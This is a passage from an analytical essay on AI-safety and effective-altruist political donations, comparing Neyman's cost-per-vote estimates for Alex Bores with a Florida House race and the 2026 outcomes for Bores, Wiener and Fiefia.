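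Another argument is that a few rich people can't fill a campaign's funding gap as they can a charity's, because federal law lets one person give a candidate only $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election. *Donation recommendations for effective altruists (July 2026)*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, lists candidates to whom one donor could give at most $64,000 in total. The same limit applies to Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire who supplies most of the movement's funding. According to the post, candidates also pay less for advertising than outside groups do and can plan all their spending around their own polling. Jeff Kaufman, who had given to Flynn's campaign in 2022, decided to give mainly to candidates in future, largely because of the cap.

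This argument mostly fails in Florida because Shooster's committees had no cap on contributions. One wealthy funder could have given Future Leaders Florida as much as all its donors gave together.

Early donations are also supposed to help a campaign more than late ones. Unions and elected officials prefer to endorse candidates who look able to win, and a strong first fundraising report can persuade rivals to stay out. Shooster's fast start, early endorsements and uncontested nomination are consistent with this. But these advantages matter most within a party. Endorsements from Democrats could do little to win him Republican votes in November, and no fundraising report was going to persuade an incumbent to withdraw.

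Finally, state legislators often move up to higher office, so a donor who helps one win a first race may be helping a future member of Congress. Neyman made the same argument about Bores, who might go on from the U.S. House to a cabinet post. This was also a reason to value a win by Shooster for more than what he could do in the Florida House.

### Neyman's estimate for Bores

Neyman tried to estimate how much a donation would raise Bores's chance of winning. New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, is safely Democratic, so the primary would decide who held the seat. Extra money changes the result only if the candidate would otherwise have lost narrowly, so the calculation begins with the probability of a narrow loss.

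In the rough version, the gap between the top two candidates is equally likely to be anything from zero to 30 points, so the chance that it is under one point is 1 in 30. Neyman put the chance that Bores would be in the top two at two-thirds and, if he was, the chance that he would be second at one-half. Multiplying the three gives a 1 in 90 chance, or 1.1%, that Bores would lose by less than a point. A simulation that assumed Micah Lasher would get about 35% of the vote and Bores 25% gave 1.45%. Neyman expected about 90,000 votes, so 1,000 votes would be slightly more than a point, and the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 came to 1.6%.

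To estimate the cost per net vote, Neyman started with $100, a rule of thumb for primaries that get little media attention. Neyman admitted having no good source for that figure, and tripled it for this race, partly because advertising in New York is expensive. At $300 each, 1,000 net votes would cost $300,000 and have a 1.6% chance of changing the result. Raising the chance of winning by one percentage point would therefore cost about $190,000.

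The last two steps adjust for timing and for the opposition's response. Neyman judged money given on the day Bores announced to be 2.5 times as useful as late money, and money given later in 2025 to be twice as useful. This cut the estimated cost of raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point to about $75,000 and $95,000, respectively. Neyman then reduced the estimated effectiveness of donations by about 10%, because a richer Bores campaign would attract more hostile spending from an AI-industry super PAC. This raised the final figures to $85,000 and $105,000. At $85,000 per point, a maximum gift of $7,000 would raise Bores's chance of winning by about 0.08 percentage points.

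A donor also has to estimate what a win is worth. Neyman guessed that having Bores in Congress would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by 1 in 5,000. At the launch-day rate, 100 percentage points would cost $8.5 million. Neyman thought that money might otherwise start about ten careers in AI governance, and preferred having Bores in Congress. In December 2025, Neyman rated a gift to Bores that month as about 25 times better than one to a standard AI safety charity, or about ten times better for a donor who cared only about preventing AI systems from taking control. Past elections can help check the estimate of votes, but the 1 in 5,000 figure is a personal judgment about how much one member of Congress can do. A donor who thinks the true figure is ten times smaller should consider a gift to Bores an ordinary one.

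Neyman lowered the estimate six months later in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, published two months before the primary. Neyman now expected a $3,500 gift to bring in about five votes, down from 12 in October. The cost had risen to $700 per net vote, mainly because so much more money had entered the race that each additional advertisement had less effect. Neyman's estimate of Bores's chance of winning had meanwhile risen from 20% to 30%.

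### The same arithmetic in District 91

Shooster would have needed about $2.6 million more to tie if each net vote cost $300, or about $6.2 million more if each cost $700.

Even the higher figure may be too optimistic for a general election. Voters in a Democratic primary choose among candidates who agree on most things, without party labels to guide them, so an endorsement or a mailer can decide their vote. In District 91, most registered Democrats and Republicans probably knew which party they would support before Shooster began advertising. A commenter on Neyman's October post guessed that one net vote in a toss-up general election for Congress costs $2,500 in television advertising. At that rate, closing the District 91 gap would have cost $22 million, though the cost in a state House race is probably lower because both sides spend less.

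Judging the donors by the final gap is a little unfair, since nobody knew it in 2023. Neyman's method instead estimates how likely a near miss was. If a donor expected Shooster to lose by 3.5 points, as Thomson had, with a standard deviation of seven points, the chance that he would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes was about 5%. That was three times the figure for Bores, because Shooster had only one opponent and both parties had recently carried the district. Even at $1,000 per net vote, raising his chance of winning by one percentage point would have cost about $190,000, the same as Neyman's figure for Bores before the adjustment for timing.

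The odds were a decent reason to give to Shooster in 2023, but a win would have achieved much less, since he would have held only one of 120 seats in a chamber that the other party controlled.

### Objections to political giving

Some effective altruists think the movement should persuade officials instead of running for office. The Forum post that criticized the Flynn campaign argued that the movement's main political asset was that it had no organized opposition, and that running candidates would create some, because every rival candidate would have a reason to attack the movement. It favored working with people already in office, on subjects where neither party had taken a firm position.

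This objection mostly doesn't apply to Bores and Wiener, because both were already legislators and donors were supporting them for work they had done. The Forum post itself made an exception for helping with campaigns. Neyman also saw the Bores race as a way to persuade other officials, because advisers were telling members of Congress that a stand on AI safety would bring expensive attacks, and a win for Bores would make them less afraid of such attacks.

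Shooster fits the objection much better. He belonged to the movement, and he was running against Gossett-Seidman, a legislator who had passed bills, some of them with Democrats. For a small fraction of $1.1 million, AI-safety advocates could have tried to interest her in a bill. She might have refused, but she would have been much more likely to pass one than a new Democratic member.

Another worry is that giving mostly to Democrats will turn AI safety into a Democratic cause. According to the same Forum post, only about 3% of effective altruists identify as right-wing, and nearly all effective altruists live in places where only a Democrat can win. If they ran for office in large numbers, they would become a faction of one party and lose influence with the other, whose votes most federal laws need. Donors have answered that they choose candidates based on what those candidates would do in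 office. The Thing of Things post also directs Republicans worried about AI to a group that recommends candidates from their own party.

Whether a donation makes AI safety look partisan depends on the kind of race as much as the candidate's party. Manhattan and San Francisco were going to send Democrats to Congress anyway, so money for Bores or Wiener didn't threaten a Republican seat. Shooster's donors were trying to take a seat from the Republicans, who ran the legislature, and some of their money went to the Democrats' fund for other Florida House races. A Republican committee chair who noticed would have seen AI safety as a partisan project.

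Campaign donations are public, so they may also hurt donors' careers. Neyman believed that the Trump administration was illegally screening some job applicants for loyalty and probably counting donations to Democrats against them. Neyman advised AI researchers with no recent donations to Democrats on record against giving small amounts such as $250, which carry a career risk and do little good. Neyman calculated that most technical researchers should still give to Bores, but that the decision was close for people in AI governance, who are more likely to want government jobs. One reader thought these fears were exaggerated, pointing out that JD Vance had called Trump an idiot and still became vice president. Others replied that people inside the government had confirmed the screening.

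Most of Shooster's donors gave before Trump won a second term, so they had less reason to consider this risk. Their gifts to Shooster were already on record, so a later gift to Bores probably added less risk.

A first-term member may also be unable to do much. In one recent Congress, only 14 of 101 new representatives were the main sponsor of a bill that passed. In Bores's case, Neyman replied that members can be useful in other ways, such as getting money for AI safety into a large spending bill or becoming the person colleagues consult on the subject. A Florida Democrat in 2025 would have had less influence. The Republican supermajority didn't need his vote for anything, so he would have had to find a Republican willing to sponsor his bill.

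### What a record in office adds

Donors could judge how Bores and Wiener would use power by what they had already done in office. Bores made AI safety his first priority after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stronger bill of Wiener's, and he used a great deal of political capital to get the RAISE Act passed. Wiener followed SB 1047 with SB 53. Shooster had less for donors to judge, with a fellowship and four sentences about AI in a candidate survey.

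A record also shows that voters have accepted the candidate before. Kaufman's main lesson from Flynn's defeat was to check early whether a candidate appeals to voters. Kaufman considered a previous local election win a very good sign, but Shooster had never won one.

A donor who insists on a record will have few candidates to choose from, and somebody has to fund the first race of the next Bores. But a newcomer could run in the primary for a safe seat in the party that controls the legislature, rather than in a general election for a seat the other party holds. Fewer people vote in a primary, and the winner of a safe majority-party seat can expect to pass bills.

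### The money and the results in 2026

By the end of March 2026, employees of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, had made 302 federal political donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer. Bores received $186,000 of this and Wiener more than $110,000. The median gift was $3,500, the most a donor can give for one election. OpenAI's employees gave just over $300,000. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose staff also gave to the two candidates, but the totals come from public federal filings.

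These sums are large compared with the $33,000 from Shooster's four known donors in AI and effective altruism. Because of the cap, at least 27 Anthropic employees must have given to Bores, whereas a few large checks were enough to start Shooster's campaign.

| Candidate | Office held before | Race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooster | None | Florida House, general election, November 2024 | Lost by 9 points |
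| Bores | New York Assembly | US House, Democratic primary, June 2026 | Lost by a few thousand votes |
| Fiefia | Utah House | Utah Senate, Republican primary, June 2026 | Won, with 69% in an early count |
| Wiener | California Senate | US House, general election, November 2026 | Won by about 11 points |

Bores lost the eight-way primary to Lasher on June 23. Campbell and Wuthmann (2026), of the New York news site Gothamist, reported that AI industry figures had spent tens of millions of dollars trying to influence the race, and that the super PAC Leading the Future had made Bores its main target. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, said the backlash to the attacks on Bores had lifted him from single digits in the polls to "within a few thousand votes" of the seat.

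The loss doesn't refute Neyman, who had given Bores at most a 30% chance. The $186,000 from Anthropic's employees was worth about 270 votes at $700 per net vote, or about 620 at $300, so even twice as much would probably not have closed the gap. The defeat was also less of a setback for AI-safety donors than it might have been, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, Axios reported, supports a moratorium on building data centers. The value of electing Bores was only the difference between him and Lasher, though Bores would probably have made AI a higher priority.

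Doug Fiefia's win in Utah the same day is closer to Shooster's case because he was also running for a state legislature. Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked in technology, ran for the state Senate on a pledge to tackle AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). The White House had pressed him to drop a bill requiring transparency from AI companies. His recent attempts to regulate AI stalled after Trump opposed them, according to KSL's *Former congressman wins special election to Utah Legislature*. Even a member of the majority can therefore fail to pass an AI law. Fiefia beat the incumbent, Dan McCay, by 5,067 votes to 2,268 in an early count that the Daily Herald published.

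AI was probably not the main reason Fiefia won. McCay blamed gas and food prices, unaffordable housing and a national mood against incumbents, in the Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026). The president of the state Senate lost his primary the same night, partly because of a backlash against data centers, according to KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026). Still, Fiefia had defied a president of his own party on AI and won a Republican primary easily. His win is better evidence that a candidate can talk about AI and still win than that donations can elect a candidate. He told Axios he would keep working on AI in the Senate.

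Wiener's race went best for the donors. When he announced, Neyman rated a gift to him as about 75% as good as one to Bores, mainly because Nancy Pelosi, who held the San Francisco seat, had not yet said whether she would retire. She announced her retirement two weeks later. *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District* (Rodríguez, 2026) reported preliminary results from the June primary of 41% for Wiener and 29% for Connie Chan, another Democrat. California puts the top two finishers on the November ballot whatever their party, so both advanced. According to the Thing of Things post, this was a particularly good race for AI-safety donors because persuading a Democratic voter to switch from one Democrat to another costs much less than winning over a Republican.

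Chan conceded on November 4, trailing Scott Wiener 44.5% to 55.5% (Zhou and Rivano Barros, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026). She had Nancy Pelosi's endorsement (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). A week later, with more than 99% of ballots counted, Wiener led by large margins in the parts of the city where turnout was high (Waldron, *Maps*, 2026).

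Wiener, who has written AI safety laws, will therefore be in Congress from January 2027, but AI-safety donors' money probably didn't decide his race. At $300 per net vote, the $110,000 that Anthropic's employees had given by March would have gained him fewer than 400 votes. About two-thirds of the city's registered voters turned out, and he won by 11 points.
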